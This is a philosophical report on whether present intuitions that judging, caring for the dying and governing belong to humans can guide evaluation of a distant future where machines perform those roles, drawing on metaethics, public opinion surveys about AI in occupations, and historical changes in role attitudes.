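# Can Present Views About Which Roles Belong to People Guide Judgement of the Distant Future?

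## The question, and three ways a present judgement could serve as an anchor

Many people hold that certain work and decisions, such as raising children, judging crimes and governing, should belong to human beings. Such views matter when judging whether a distant technological future would be good, because in many imagined futures machines do these things. But views about who should do what have changed before and will probably change again, so it is unclear how far a view held today can guide judgement of a future centuries away. The question belongs to ethics and to metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what moral claims are and what, if anything, makes them true.

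Suppose that three centuries from now, machines give every criminal verdict and care for everyone who is dying. They convict fewer innocent people and acquit fewer guilty ones than human judges and juries ever did. They also control pain better and notice distress sooner than human nurses could. Nobody alive has held either role, and nobody minds. Many readers will still feel that something has gone wrong. This report asks how much weight that feeling should have when we judge such a future.

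Present courts are far from the example. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in pretrial, sentencing and parole decisions, covers software that human judges consult. The hospices have a closer parallel, but it is fictional. In *Robots in aged care* (2015), the philosopher Robert Sparrow describes a windowless nursing home between two factories, staffed entirely by robots. Machines turn, lift and bathe the residents, and robot companions chat with them endlessly. The residents laugh and seem happy. Sparrow grants that they may be happier than they would be in a present-day home with tired and sometimes rude staff, but he still calls the place a dystopia.

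He starts with an intuition that he hopes some readers share, then explains it. He argues that happiness cannot be the whole of a good life, because a permanent morphine drip would be a bad way to care for anyone. Getting what one wants cannot be the whole of it either, because people in miserable situations lower their ambitions to fit. He concludes that some goods must count even when a person does not notice their absence. Two of these goods, recognition and respect, explain his verdict on the nursing home. Recognition consists of relations that acknowledge someone as a particular and valued member of a community. Respect consists of relations that give a person's ends the same weight as other people's. He thinks machines can imitate recognition and respect but cannot provide them.

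### What a role intuition claims

A role intuition is a judgement, not first derived from a theory, that certain work or decisions should belong to people. A theory may come later, as Sparrow's does. Legal writers start from such judgements too. For example, *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024), an article against AI judges, lists in a footnote other scholars who share its author's intuition.

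"People should do this" can mean two different things. One is that people do it better, a claim that fails if machines turn out to do it better. Hasday (2025) discusses robot judges in these terms, asking whether their efficiency would make up for any actual or possible loss of accuracy. On that approach, there is nothing to object to about the courts in the example, because their verdicts are stipulated to be more accurate.

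The other claim is that people should do it even if they do it worse. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, defend a claim of this kind for criminal juries. They think it matters that those who judge can also be judged, so that a juror can look at the defendant and think "that could be me". They call this role-reversibility, and conclude that a legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, add that role-reversibility makes room for mercy, which they think nobody could automate even in principle. Their reason for keeping some judgement human is meant to hold even if machines become superior by every utilitarian measure, so it applies fully to the example as long as the defendants are still human.

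Sparrow's argument fits neither claim neatly. If recognition is part of good care, and only persons can give it, then a machine that never misses a dose still gives worse care in one respect, and "people do this better" stays true however skilled the machine becomes. In the example, the machines are assumed to be skilled, but whether their care is worse in that respect is left open. A reader who objects to the hospices has to work out whether they object because the dying lack something, or because the role should belong to people whatever the dying receive. Opinion research does not necessarily separate these two reasons. The legal commentator David Lat, in *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, mentions findings that people see human judges as fairer than AI judges, but a respondent could give that answer for either reason.

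### Evidence, starting point, final standard

An anchor is a present judgement that someone uses to assess a distant future. There are three ways to use an anchor, and a person may reject one way and still accept another.

Someone may treat the judgement as evidence, much as a doctor treats a patient's report of pain. Unease about the machine courts makes it more likely that the arrangement lacks something valuable, but doesn't prove it. How much more likely depends on how often people would feel uneasy if nothing were missing. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reader is at first 30 per cent confident that the courts have lost something valuable, and that people would feel uneasy about 80 per cent of futures with such a loss and 20 per cent of those without one. The unease should then raise the reader's confidence to about 63 per cent. If people would feel uneasy about 60 per cent of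 the futures without a loss, because almost any strange arrangement upsets them, the reader's confidence should rise only to about 36 per cent. A reader who uses the judgement as evidence may say that there is some reason to suspect a loss, and should then look for it, but can't yet conclude that the future is bad.

A judgement can also serve as a revisable starting point. It then needs no record of reliability, because inquiry has to begin somewhere and the judgement stands only until there is reason to revise it. *Future of Values. Some reflections*, a post on a University of Turku blog, argues that nobody can escape their current values when asking which future values would be desirable, and that the main task is to revise them. In its example, scientists now prize simple explanations partly because human minds are limited. If computers could handle complex models that predict better,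 scientists might lose the preference for simplicity but still want to cope with important phenomena. The preference for human verdicts might change in the same way if it rests on a wish that nobody be condemned by an unaccountable power, and if machine courts could satisfy that wish. Until someone shows that they do, a person who starts from the judgement may say that the future in the example is worse, but must be ready to withdraw that claim.

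The present judgement can serve as a final evaluative standard. An evaluative standard is a set of values for rating outcomes as better or worse, and it is final if no later argument or experience can correct it. Someone who uses the present judgement this way may say that the world in the example is worse because it handed over its verdicts, and that its inhabitants' contentment does not change this.

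A fixed standard could guard against later generations approving of a disaster. *Future of Values* raises the possibility that people could steer towards a moral catastrophe and steer their values along with it, until their successors judged the catastrophe to be perfect. The result would still count as a catastrophe only under a standard that later approval could not change. But earlier generations could have fixed their standards just as firmly. John Danaher, in *Axiological Futurism*, recalls that for a very long time most societies took slaves and women to be morally inferior to property-owning men. Anyone who had made that view permanent would have to judge the present to be a decline.

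### Judging, predicting and binding

Judging a future means saying how good or bad it would be, while predicting it means saying how likely it is. Danaher applies this distinction to values themselves, separating the question of how human values should change from the question of how they will. Answering the second question involves looking for both intellectual and material causes. He thinks it is probably no accident, for instance, that slavery was legally abolished after the industrial revolution was under way and machines had reduced the need for slave labour. In the example, one could similarly predict that cheap and accurate machine verdicts will spread, that people will lose the habit of judging, and that after some generations they will stop valuing it. That forecast could be entirely correct without settling whether the change was a loss. Conversely, Sparrow doubts that people will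 ever be cared for entirely by robots, but his doubt does not weaken his verdict on a world in which they are.

In practice the two activities affect each other. Danaher notes that a picture of future values can entice people to bring those values about or frighten people into lobbying against them. *Future of Values* adds that what later people find desirable depends partly on what present people decide, so present people cannot simply find out what later people will prefer and aim for it.

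Binding later people is different again. A philosopher who calls the courts in the example worse binds nobody, but a legislature that passed an unrepealable ban on machine verdicts would bind the people of the example. Regina Rini (2015), in a guest post on Eric Schwitzgebel's blog, sets out arguments for and against shaping later people's morality, whether through the design of institutions or, one day, through gene editing. One argument in favour is that if present people can make their successors more caring or more just, they seem to have a moral reason to do so. Another is that some projects, such as ending racism, take several generations to finish. On the other side, hardly anyone should be confident enough to fix attitudes on every subject, including the ethics of media that won't be invented for a century. Present attitudes may also reflect the interests of the powerful, who would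 probably control the tools, and later people could resent an influence on their morality that they had no means of removing.

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, the philosopher Bernard Williams firmly rejects binding future generations to present values. He thinks it is good to have confidence in one's values, but that imposing them on future generations would also require a conviction that they are objective, which he considers misguided. He would leave later people the means of an adequate life, present knowledge, and the practice of free inquiry, though people have reason to pass on more to their own children.

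The extreme case of binding is lock-in, in which one set of values or institutions holds for so long that later people cannot revise it. An UnHerd article on the philosopher Will MacAskill describes his fear that humanity might irrevocably adopt values that lead it into darkness. Rini's objections and MacAskill's fear both count against binding, but neither shows that the judgement behind it was false. Someone can think the machines risk a grave loss and still oppose any permanent ban on them.

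### As much metaethics as the question needs

Moral realism says that moral claims are true or false independently of anyone's attitudes. According to a review of Williams's book in The New York Review of Books, this means that the justification of a moral belief depends on its relation to the world, so the belief may amount to knowledge, as a scientific belief may. Anti-realism denies attitude-independent moral truths. A realist can easily say that a role intuition might be evidence of a moral fact about courts or care. An anti-realist has to say it is evidence of something else, such as what people would endorse if they knew more and thought longer.

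Both views allow for values to change. Danaher points out that even if moral truths are timeless, people's awareness of them and attitudes towards them change, sometimes perhaps for the worse.

In its simplest form, relativism is the view that a group's judgements apply only to that group. Williams shows that anti-realists need not accept this, though people often suppose they must. People whose outlook lacks an objective foundation can still use it to make claims about the whole world, so an anti-realist may call the future in the example bad without contradiction. But Williams thinks that people who learn how much ethical outlooks vary should not carry on exactly as before. He proposes a limited "relativism of distance". A confrontation between two outlooks is real when some group could live by either of them in its actual circumstances without losing its hold on reality. It is notional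 when at least one of the outlooks is not such an option. Nobody can now live as a Bronze Age chief or a medieval samurai, and Williams suggests that people may reasonably withhold words like "right" and "wrong" from such ways of life.

Williams extends the idea to the future. Nobody can yet live in a society whose courts run without people, so the confrontation looks notional. But his relativism applies to whole outlooks rather than to single practices taken out of them, and he allows that justice may be an exception, since past ideas of justice still have a claim on modern people. If justice is an exception, we might still be able to judge the criminal verdicts by present standards, even if we could not judge the care of the dying that way.

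### The sceptical argument

A sceptic about role intuitions can put the case in four steps.

1. Role intuitions reflect present conditions.
2. They will probably change.
3. People now have no reason to privilege the present version over the versions that will replace it.
4. So role intuitions cannot guide judgement of distant outcomes.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, supports the sceptic on premise 1. He accepts that democratic government needs role-reversible judges as long as judges are human. But role-reversibility serves further ends, and AI judges might secure those ends by other means, in which case the requirement would lapse along with the human judges. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson resist the premise, because their reason for requiring role-reversible judges depends on who is on trial rather than on how good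 the machines are. The roles people now want to keep for people, and their reasons, also bear on premise 1. Complaints about the errors of current software support it, while reasons that would apply to any machine count against it. The summary of the University of Oxford's *2015 Uehiro Lectures* (2015) gives a more general reason to distrust present views, which is that most people in contemporary liberal societies have no developed ideas about the values they hope later generations will realise. Their intuitions about the institutions of the distant future may therefore be borrowed from present ones.

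The history of changing roles supports premise 2, and any role that stayed with the same kind of holder through great upheavals would be evidence against it. How much anyone knows about the coming change also matters. In *The Normative Significance of Future Moral Revolutions*, Danaher and Hopster (2022) distinguish eight responses to the prospect of moral upheaval, without endorsing any, and find that the response depends on metaethical assumptions and on how certain the change is. Knowing only that views about juries will change gives much less reason to revise them than knowing which view will win and why.

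Most of the dispute concerns premise 3. Expected change supports the premise if later people will have learned something, but supports it much less if their values will merely have drifted through habit, competition or chance. The charge of status quo bias also supports it, since people may favour human judges because human judges are what they have, which gives no reason to trust the intuition. The defence of attachment opposes the premise on the ground that people can have reason to preserve what they already value even when something else would score higher. The question of whose values should score the future could support or weaken the premise, depending on the answer. The present version has a privilege that needs no justification if evaluators can only ever use their own values, but it has no privilege if the people who will live under the machine courts have the better claim to score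 them.

The method of reflective equilibrium, in which people revise their judgements and principles until the two fit together, challenges the step from 3 to 4. A final standard needs the privilege that premise 3 denies, but a starting point may not. A witness can also provide useful evidence without being the best witness. Leaving the question to later, better-informed reflection concedes more to the sceptic. Supporters of this proposal can accept 4 as a description of present judgement and use idealised values, the ones people would hold with full information and after ideal reflection, to judge whether the courts and hospices of the example are a loss.

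## What people now want to leave to people, and on what grounds

If role intuitions only reflect present conditions, as the sceptic claims, people should drop them when they imagine those conditions changing. Simon Friis and James W. Riley of Harvard Business School tested this for one condition, how good the machines are. For *Performance or Principle*, an October 2025 working paper, they surveyed 2,357 US adults about 940 occupations. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, each participant rated a sample of the occupations twice, first for AI as it then was and then for an imagined AI that does the job better than people and at lower cost.

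Participants supported automating 30 per cent of the occupations with the AI of 2025, and 58 per cent of them with the imagined AI. So for more than a quarter of the occupations, participants' objections to AI seem to have depended on its being worse or more expensive than people.

Another 12 per cent stayed off limits however good the AI was, including caregiving, therapy and spiritual leadership. Friis and Riley attribute this to moral repugnance, which they measured on a scale from 1 to 7. A high score means that people think using AI in the role is wrong in itself, whatever the benefits. The scale covers concerns about human dignity and betrayal, and the belief that some uses are simply forbidden. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), a blog post about the paper, lists scores including 5.91 for clergy, 5.86 for childcare workers, 5.64 for marriage and family therapists, 5.52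 for athletes and only 2.17 for file clerks. The closest role on the list to the criminal judges in the example is administrative law judge, which scored 5.62. These judges hear disputes over matters such as government benefits.

For the remaining 30 per cent or so of occupations, people did not support automation even if AI were better and cheaper, but they did not find it morally unacceptable either. Worry about workers' incomes or disbelief that the machines would really be better could explain some of this.

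The occupations that the public protects tend to pay more, and their workers are disproportionately White and female. Friis and Riley warn that resistance to AI could therefore reinforce economic and racial inequality, while partly reducing inequality between men and women. The pattern also gives some reason to be cautious about the intuitions themselves, since people may think a job is suited to humans partly because of who holds it. But the pattern is only weak evidence of this, because people could also have good reasons to protect work that women mostly do, such as childcare.

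### What people can report about an imagined machine

Because the same people gave both ratings, the rise from 30 to 58 per cent cannot come from a difference between two groups. But the imagined AI was both better and cheaper, so the rise does not show which mattered. Some participants may also have felt they were expected to relent when the survey described a better machine.

The refusals are harder to interpret. A believer who thinks only a person can give absolution won't accept that a machine could do it better than a priest. When a survey tells them to imagine such a machine, they may refuse it because they don't accept the description. Their answer will look like an objection to using a machine however well it performs, although they think the machine fails at the job. Childcare could work the same way, if part of the job is to be someone who loves the child.

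Participants also answered as people living in the United States in 2025. Someone who finds a robot nursery repugnant may be picturing children who know that other children have human carers. Nobody asked participants about a world like the one in the example, where no one alive has held the role and no one minds. Their answers are good evidence that better and cheaper machines would not be enough to change their view now, but they don't show that nothing would change it or that the view is right.

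Most participants in the two studies behind *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* did not oppose using AI. Most of those who did indicated that their view would not change even if AI proved beneficial, which the researchers take as a sign of moral intuition rather than deliberate reasoning. But someone who had reached Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's view of juries by reasoning would give the same answer. The researchers also found that a single attitude best explained people's views of four applications of AI, so some apparent views about judges or nurses may be views about AI in general.

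In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked 589 US adults about 100 ways of using or treating AI, from thanking an assistant to letting AI determine criminal sentences. Each participant looked at 12 cases, ticked which of five qualities applied (risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, or reducing accountability), and then rated how acceptable each case was. Systematic differences between the cases accounted for 36.7 per cent of the variation in the ratings. The researchers predicted each case's average rating from the share of people who had ticked each quality, using a model fitted to the other 99 cases. These predictions accounted for 91.4 per cent of the variation between cases. With risk and benefit alone, the figure fell to 69.6 per cent, so people's judgements involve more than a comparison of risks with benefits.

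The 91.4 per cent figure is weaker evidence of people's reasons than it looks, because someone who already dislikes a use may tick the bad qualities to match. To allow for this, the researchers averaged the ticks of people who accepted a use with those of people who rejected it, and the five qualities then predicted only 46.6 per cent of the variation. Also, "unnatural" had the largest coefficient of the five for uses by organisations, but it is hardly a reason. Someone who calls it unnatural for a machine to sentence criminals is saying little more than that a human should do it.

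### Judges, doctors and governments

People have views about particular decisions as well as whole jobs. In a Pew Research Center survey of September 2025, 73 per cent of Americans said that AI should play no role in advising people about their faith in God, and about two-thirds said the same about judging whether two people could fall in love. But 66 per cent accepted at least a small role for it in developing medicines, and 61 per cent in identifying suspects in a crime. Sixty per cent opposed any role for AI in decisions about how to govern the country, according to Axios' *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything* (2025). People who answered "no role" ruled out even advice from AI.

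People in several countries are wary of using AI in legal decisions. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of attitude research, describes a 2018 Pew survey in which 56 per cent of Americans found it unacceptable to use algorithms to score the risk posed by people up for parole. It also describes a 2024 US study by Kim and Peng, in which people generally preferred human judges to AI, though members of racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI judges more than the majority did. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026) cites similar results from Germany and the Netherlands. In one German survey of 71 tasks, people saw deciding legal cases as a high-risk use of AI with little benefit to society. Eriksson and colleagues note from earlier research that people accept AI in medicine more readily for administrative or assistive tasks than for diagnosing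 and treating patients on its own.

The widest comparison is *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, for which Dong, Conway and colleagues surveyed 500 people in each country. Participants rated how much a good judge, doctor, care worker, religious worker, manager or journalist needs each of eight traits, such as warmth, fairness and competence. They also rated how far AI at its full potential could have those traits, and how much they feared AI in each occupation. Fear tended to be higher where people saw a larger gap between what the role required and what AI could offer. A press release from the science news service idw reports higher fear in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, especially about doctors and judges, and lower fear in Japan, China and Turkey.

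These differences support the sceptic to some extent, since people's intuitions depend on where they live. But two people who disagree about AI judges may agree about what a judge should be like and disagree only about machines. Their disagreement is then factual, and better information could settle it. People can also disagree about the role itself, as when people in one country want a warm judge and people in another do not much care.

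People do not always prefer a human. In five studies reported in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026), people rated AI above humans at upholding moral rules already set by others, because they suspected the humans, but not the AI, of ulterior motives. Schenk's *Heartless Rulez!* (2025) found both attitudes in a survey experiment on AI in criminal courts with 793 students in Switzerland. Both the consistent, impersonal application of rules and the capacity to understand the people involved affected how permissible the students found an AI judge. The lack of empathy mattered most to students who placed a high value on contact with others. Someone could therefore want a machine to apply the law and a person to decide cases the law did not foresee.

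### Competence

Much of the resistance in these surveys comes from the belief that machines do the job worse. That reason no longer applies once machines do it better, provided that "better" covers everything the job is for. The verdicts in the example meet this condition, but the sentencing may not, because accurate verdicts do not guarantee fitting punishments. The hospice care also meets it, unless the job includes something like warmth. A machine might learn to behave warmly, but that would not be enough if warmth requires feeling something for the patient.

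The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum gives a version of this ground in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), arguing that because nobody now knows how to make computers wise, nobody should now give them tasks that demand wisdom. Taken alone, this argument would no longer exclude a computer from serving as a judge if someone learned how to make it wise.

### Accountability

A convicted person may want someone to answer for the verdict. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024), an article on why people object to biased AI, connects this with conscience. People generally think longer and more deeply about a decision when they know others can judge them for it. A machine has no conscience to slow it down, and the people who run it can avoid guilt by treating the decision as the program's. Weizenbaum had a related fear about large computer systems. Many programmers build and patch them until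 no one understands the whole, and then no one feels responsible for the results.

This ground would no longer apply if some person or institution answered for each machine verdict and could explain it, overturn it and compensate the victim of a mistake. It would also no longer apply if machines became fit to be blamed, which would require blame to matter to them. Better accuracy does not meet either condition. The courts in the example still convict some innocent people, and the example leaves out who hears their appeals. A human board could hear them, but after three centuries without human judges, its members might be unable to tell a bad verdict from a good one. Before condemning the courts, someone who objects on this ground has reason to ask how they correct mistakes, and the same applies to a hospice that gives a fatal dose.

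Present institutions do not fully satisfy the demand for accountability either. Juries in common-law countries usually give no reasons for a verdict, and nobody punishes a juror for an honest mistake. If accountability is the reason to leave criminal judgement to people, it is also a reason to object to how people now judge, and a machine court with a good appeals system might do better.

### The dignity of the person judged or cared for

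Weizenbaum's objection to machine judges also has no time limit. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, had asked what judges know that nobody could tell a computer, and had answered that there was nothing. Weizenbaum found the question itself obscene. He granted that computers might decide some cases correctly, but thought they would always do so on a basis no human being should accept. A computer does not share a human body, upbringing or history, so in his view its intelligence must remain alien to human concerns. For similar reasons he rejected putting a computer in any role that involves interpersonal respect, understanding and love. The best-known version of his own program ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' remarks back into questions. He was appalled when it prompted psychiatrists to propose automated therapy.

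People who say that a machine judge or nurse offends a person's dignity can mean two things. They may mean that it is an insult. A patient who gets a machine while others get a nurse may conclude that nobody thought them worth a nurse's time. This objection depends on the contrast, so it no longer applies when everyone gets the machine and nobody takes it as a slight, as in the example. Or they may mean that the patient lacks something only a person can give, such as the recognition that Sparrow finds missing from his robot nursing home. The patient would still lack this even if everyone got a machine and was content with it, unless the machines were themselves capable of recognition, which might require them to be persons.

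Even then, the missing recognition may not have to come from the nurse. The example leaves open whether relatives and friends sit with the dying. If they do, they may provide the recognition while machines manage the pain, and the objection would apply only to people who die without human company. A substitute is harder to find in the courts, because the defendant's family has no part in the verdict. So on Weizenbaum's view, every defendant in the example is wronged, even those the machines rightly acquit.

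The weak point in Weizenbaum's view is the inference that an alien intelligence must judge on an unacceptable basis. A machine could convict because the evidence shows that the defendant committed the offence, and a human judge should convict for the same reason. Participants in the study by Nyilasy and colleagues saw the absence of human motives as an advantage in applying settled rules. Defendants with reason to fear a judge's prejudices might agree, which could be one reason minorities approve more of AI judges. Weizenbaum's argument is more convincing for mercy or for comforting the dying, where it matters more whether the one who responds knows what it is to suffer.

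### The worth of the activity to the one who does it

The athletes' high repugnance score seems to reflect a belief that the point of sport is for people to do it, rather than a worry about competence, accountability or care. A machine could easily outrun any sprinter, but people would still have reason to race. Some workers feel the same way about parts of their jobs. In *Future of Work with AI Agents (2025)*, a survey of US workers, the most common reason for wanting a task automated was to free up time for high-value work. People who create content were happy to automate the tedious parts of their workflow but resisted automating the creation itself.

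In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), Danaher separates the worth of activities from the worth of jobs. He defines work as activity that people do for an economic reward or in the hope of one. He argues that such work is bad for most people, partly because employers dominate them and their terms are insecure, and that society should speed up its disappearance. But he also worries about automation outside work. If machines do the discovering and the helping, good results in the world no longer depend on what people do, and people may become passive recipients of benefits. His preferred response is a life built largely around games in a broad sense, where people can develop skill and achieve things even though little outside the game depends on the result.

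This ground no longer applies when people can get the same good from another activity, or can still do the original one without anybody relying on them. It gives little support to human juries in the example. Any wisdom people gain from serving is a real benefit, but keeping juries for the jurors' sake would mean convicting more innocent people. Mock trials could preserve some of the benefit without harming defendants. The hospices are different, because caring for a dying parent may have a worth that no game reproduces. But relatives could take part in the care while machines make sure that nothing goes wrong. The ground therefore supports only giving people a chance to take part, and it is an objection to the hospices in the example only if they leave no room for that.

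The contentment in the example is less reassuring because nobody alive has held either role, so nobody can compare life with the activity to life without it. We would expect people not to mind if nothing was lost, but also if they had never known what they lost.

### Self-government

Many of the Americans who want AI kept out of governing may think that the people who live under a power should exercise it. This differs from wanting accountability, because a population whose machine rulers explained every decision and corrected every mistake would still not be governing itself.

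On one view, self-government allows delegation. People already hand decisions to officials, and could hand them to machines if they did so freely and could take them back. Self-government would then be no reason to keep a role from a machine that held its power on those terms. Ebrahimi Afrouzi's suggestion that AI judges might serve democratic ends by other means fits this view. On a stricter view, self-government consists of taking part in public decisions, so people end it by handing those decisions over, however freely they do so. Self-government would then stop being a reason to reserve the decisions for people only if the decisions were no longer public or machines had become fellow citizens.

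The example does not say who makes the criminal law. If people still make it and the machines only apply it, most of self-government survives on the first view. Much depends on whether the people could take the courts back, which would be difficult after three centuries without human judges. Their contentment is not consent, because nobody has asked them. On the stricter view, losing the jury already reduces self-government, since jury service is one of the few ways ordinary citizens exercise state power themselves. The hospices hardly raise the issue. A dying person has a strong claim to control their own care, but a machine could follow their instructions as faithfully as a nurse.

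### What a survey answer leaves out

Suppose two people both give machine judges a 7 on the repugnance scale that Friis and Riley use. One objects because nobody is accountable for the verdict, and the other thinks a defendant is owed judgement by someone who could also be put on trial. If the courts in the example added a strong human appeals board, the first person should drop the objection, but the second should not. The scale measures how wrong people think a use of AI is, so it doesn't distinguish these two reasons, and neither does the fact that both people would still object if the machines performed better.

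A survey could better identify people's grounds by changing one condition at a time. For instance, it could keep the machine's accuracy fixed and vary whether a person answers for its mistakes or whether the defendant's fellow citizens can overrule it. People may still misreport their grounds, or think of one only after someone asks. Some will keep the intuition even when every ground they offer no longer applies. Whether the intuition then still deserves any initial credibility is a question for the method of reflective equilibrium.

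In judging the distant future, the grounds for an intuition about which roles belong to people matter more than its strength. An intuition based on competence gives no reason to object to the verdicts in the example, even if the person who holds it still feels it strongly. One based on a kind of recognition that only persons can give applies as fully in three centuries as it does today, as long as the dying are people and the machines are not.

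## How judgements about proper roles have changed

In 1937 the polling company Gallup asked Americans whether they would vote for a woman for president if she were qualified in every other respect, and a third said yes. The share passed half in the 1950s and 90 per cent by the end of the 1990s, and it was 94 per cent in 2019. Someone who was 21 in 1937 could have seen the majority view of that year become rare before turning 85.

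Views about paid work changed just as much. In the late 1930s about four in five Americans disapproved of a married woman earning money if her husband could support her, but by the late 1990s about four in five approved. The Depression probably explains some of the early disapproval, because jobs were scarce and many people thought each household should have only one. A later question in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of US adults, depends less on the state of the economy. In 1977 about two thirds agreed that everyone is better off if the man achieves outside the home and the woman looks after the home and family. By 2012 only about a third agreed, although agreement had risen slightly for a few years in the late 1990s.

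These polls support the sceptic's second premise, that role intuitions will probably change, but they don't show why views changed in the past. As with machine judges, someone could reserve a role for men because they think men do it better, or because they think it belongs to men however well women would do it.

### Beliefs about who is able

*Gender Stereotypes Have Changed* (Eagly, Nater and colleagues, 2019) combined 16 nationally representative US polls from 1946 to 2018, with 30,093 respondents. The polls asked whether a trait was more true of women or of men, or equally true of both. The researchers sorted the traits into competence (such as intelligence and creativity), agency (such as ambition and courage) and communion (such as affection and compassion).

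The share of poll respondents who said that women and men were equally competent rose from 25 per cent in 1946 to 70 per cent in 2018. According to the University of Bern's *Intercultural knowledge*, almost two thirds of people in a 1946 poll saw a difference in intelligence between the sexes. Eagly and colleagues found that, among those who did, 34 per cent thought women were more intelligent and 66 per cent thought men were. Northwestern University's *Women No Longer Regarded as Less Competent Than Men* reports that in 2018, 86 per cent saw no difference, 9 per cent thought women were more intelligent and 5 per cent thought men were.

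The figures of 25 and 70 per cent are only loosely comparable. The 1946 questions on competence were about inventing things, accepting new ideas and handling details thoroughly, while those of 2018 were about being creative, intelligent, innovative and organised. People also answered face to face in 1946 and online in 2018. Among people who saw a difference in competence between men and women, the share who favoured women rose over the decades. This rise remained significant when the researchers allowed for the polling method and when they left out the polls from 1946 and 1950. The similar rise for intelligence was not significant in either case.

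The belief that men have more agency showed no significant change in seven decades. Yet over roughly the same period, the share of people willing to vote for a woman president rose from a third to nearly all. Eagly thinks most leadership roles require more agency than communion, so many people seem to have kept a belief that counts against women as leaders but stopped concluding that women should not lead. Some respondents may have given pollsters the answer they thought respectable. But if the change is mostly real, new beliefs about women's abilities cannot fully explain it. Some people must have changed their minds about what the presidency requires, whether an average difference between the sexes should count against a particular candidate, or whether the role belongs to men at all.

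Eagly and colleagues explain the stereotypes with social role theory, which holds that people infer what others are like from the work they see them do. Women's participation in the US labour force rose from 32 per cent in 1950 to 57 per cent in 2018, and many women entered jobs that require higher education, so people came to see women as more competent. But men still hold more positions of authority, and women still do more of the jobs that involve helping others. At least half of US employees would have to swap jobs to end the division between men's and women's work.

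If this theory is right, beliefs about who suits a role come partly from seeing who holds it, which supports the sceptic's first premise. People who had only seen machines give verdicts would probably think machines suited to the role, even if the machines judged badly. But the same applies to people now, who have only seen humans give verdicts.

Average opinion can change because individuals change their minds or because younger people replace older ones. Eagly and colleagues found that, within the same poll, younger respondents were not significantly more likely than older ones to credit women with competence. This suggests that the shift happened at least partly because people of all ages changed their minds.

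### Life insurance and in vitro fertilisation

When women entered politics and paid work, roles passed from some people to others. Machines would take roles away from people altogether, so closer precedents may be cases where a market or a technology entered a protected part of life.

In *Morals and Markets* (1979), the sociologist Viviana Zelizer describes how Americans came to accept life insurance. In the early nineteenth century, many thought it sacrilegious to put a price on a life and expected relatives and neighbours to look after widows and orphans. Sales grew quickly from the 1840s, and by the end of the century many people saw buying a policy as part of a good father's duty. People still valued providing for a family, but had changed their minds about how to do it. There were no opinion polls, so historians rely on sales figures and on what clergy, insurers and their critics wrote,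 which may not match what ordinary families thought.

In vitro fertilisation, in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, gained acceptance faster. In a 1969 Harris poll, a majority of Americans reportedly thought that making babies this way was against God's will. The first such baby, Louise Brown, was born in July 1978, and in a Gallup poll that August 60 per cent favoured the procedure. In 2024, 82 per cent told Gallup it was morally acceptable. The polls used different questions, so they cannot show exactly how far opinion moved. The birth of a healthy baby may also have calmed fears about deformity without addressing anyone's religious objections.

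In both cases people handed over only part of a role. The insurance company paid the widow but did not bring up her children, and the laboratory fertilised the egg but the parents raised the child. Someone could accept both practices and still think that only people should raise children. In the example of the courts, by contrast, machines have taken over the whole job of reaching verdicts.

### Growing less fond of robots

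Familiarity does not always make people more favourable to a technology. In *Are robots becoming unpopular?* (2019), Timo Gnambs and Markus Appel compared the European Union's Eurobarometer surveys from 2012, 2014 and 2017, and found that people in its member states had become less favourable to robots. The share with a positive view fell from about 70 per cent in 2012 to about 61 per cent in 2017, though the 2017 question covered AI as well as robots. The decline seems to have stopped since then. In a 2024 Eurobarometer survey about work, just over 60 per cent had a positive view of robots and AI.

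American opinion has since moved in a similar direction. In Pew surveys, the share of US adults who felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 50 per cent in 2025, as AI use spread quickly. The surveys measure general attitudes, and someone who worries about AI may still be happy for it to read X-rays. But the results are a reason not to assume that people will come to accept machine judges just because they become common.

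### How technology changes values

Technology can change values by changing what people give up to hold them. Before 1978 an infertile couple gave up nothing by objecting to in vitro fertilisation, because nobody could offer it. Afterwards the same objection could mean going without a child. Van de Poel and Kudina (2022), in *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change*, note that assisted reproduction also created new expectations about people's right to have children. Technology can shift what people regard as normal, too. In their example, glass office doors lead people to expect openness at work, and employees come to value privacy less and get used to being watched.

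Their main concern is a third process, in which technology creates situations that people can't resolve with their existing values. They build on the American philosopher John Dewey and treat values as tools for evaluation that people carry over from earlier experience and partly share with others. Dewey thought inquiry starts from what he called an indeterminate situation, in which people feel that something is wrong but can't yet say what. They use their existing values as hypotheses about what is at stake, try out a solution, and see whether it resolves the situation, and they may revise those values along the way.

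People sometimes reinterpret a value only for the case at hand, which van de Poel and Kudina call value dynamism. In 2013, Google introduced Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera, and promised wearers control over their own data. This idea of privacy did not help the people around them, who could not tell whether a wearer in a locker room or on a date was filming. So they came up with other ideas of privacy, including being left alone by strangers in public.

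Van de Poel and Kudina use the term value adaptation for cases where a new interpretation of a value spreads to other situations and becomes general. Their example is the "right to be forgotten", which Europe recognised in 2014 after years in which people had lost jobs over old photographs and search results. In value emergence, people develop a new value because existing ones don't help. Sustainability became a prominent value after a United Nations commission published the Brundtland report in 1987, although the term goes back to German forestry in 1713.

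The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. Van de Poel and Kudina concede that the right to be forgotten could fit any of them, since a British law of 1974 already allowed people to leave some convictions behind after a number of years. Whether a value counts as new or as an old one in a new form can depend on how someone describes it.

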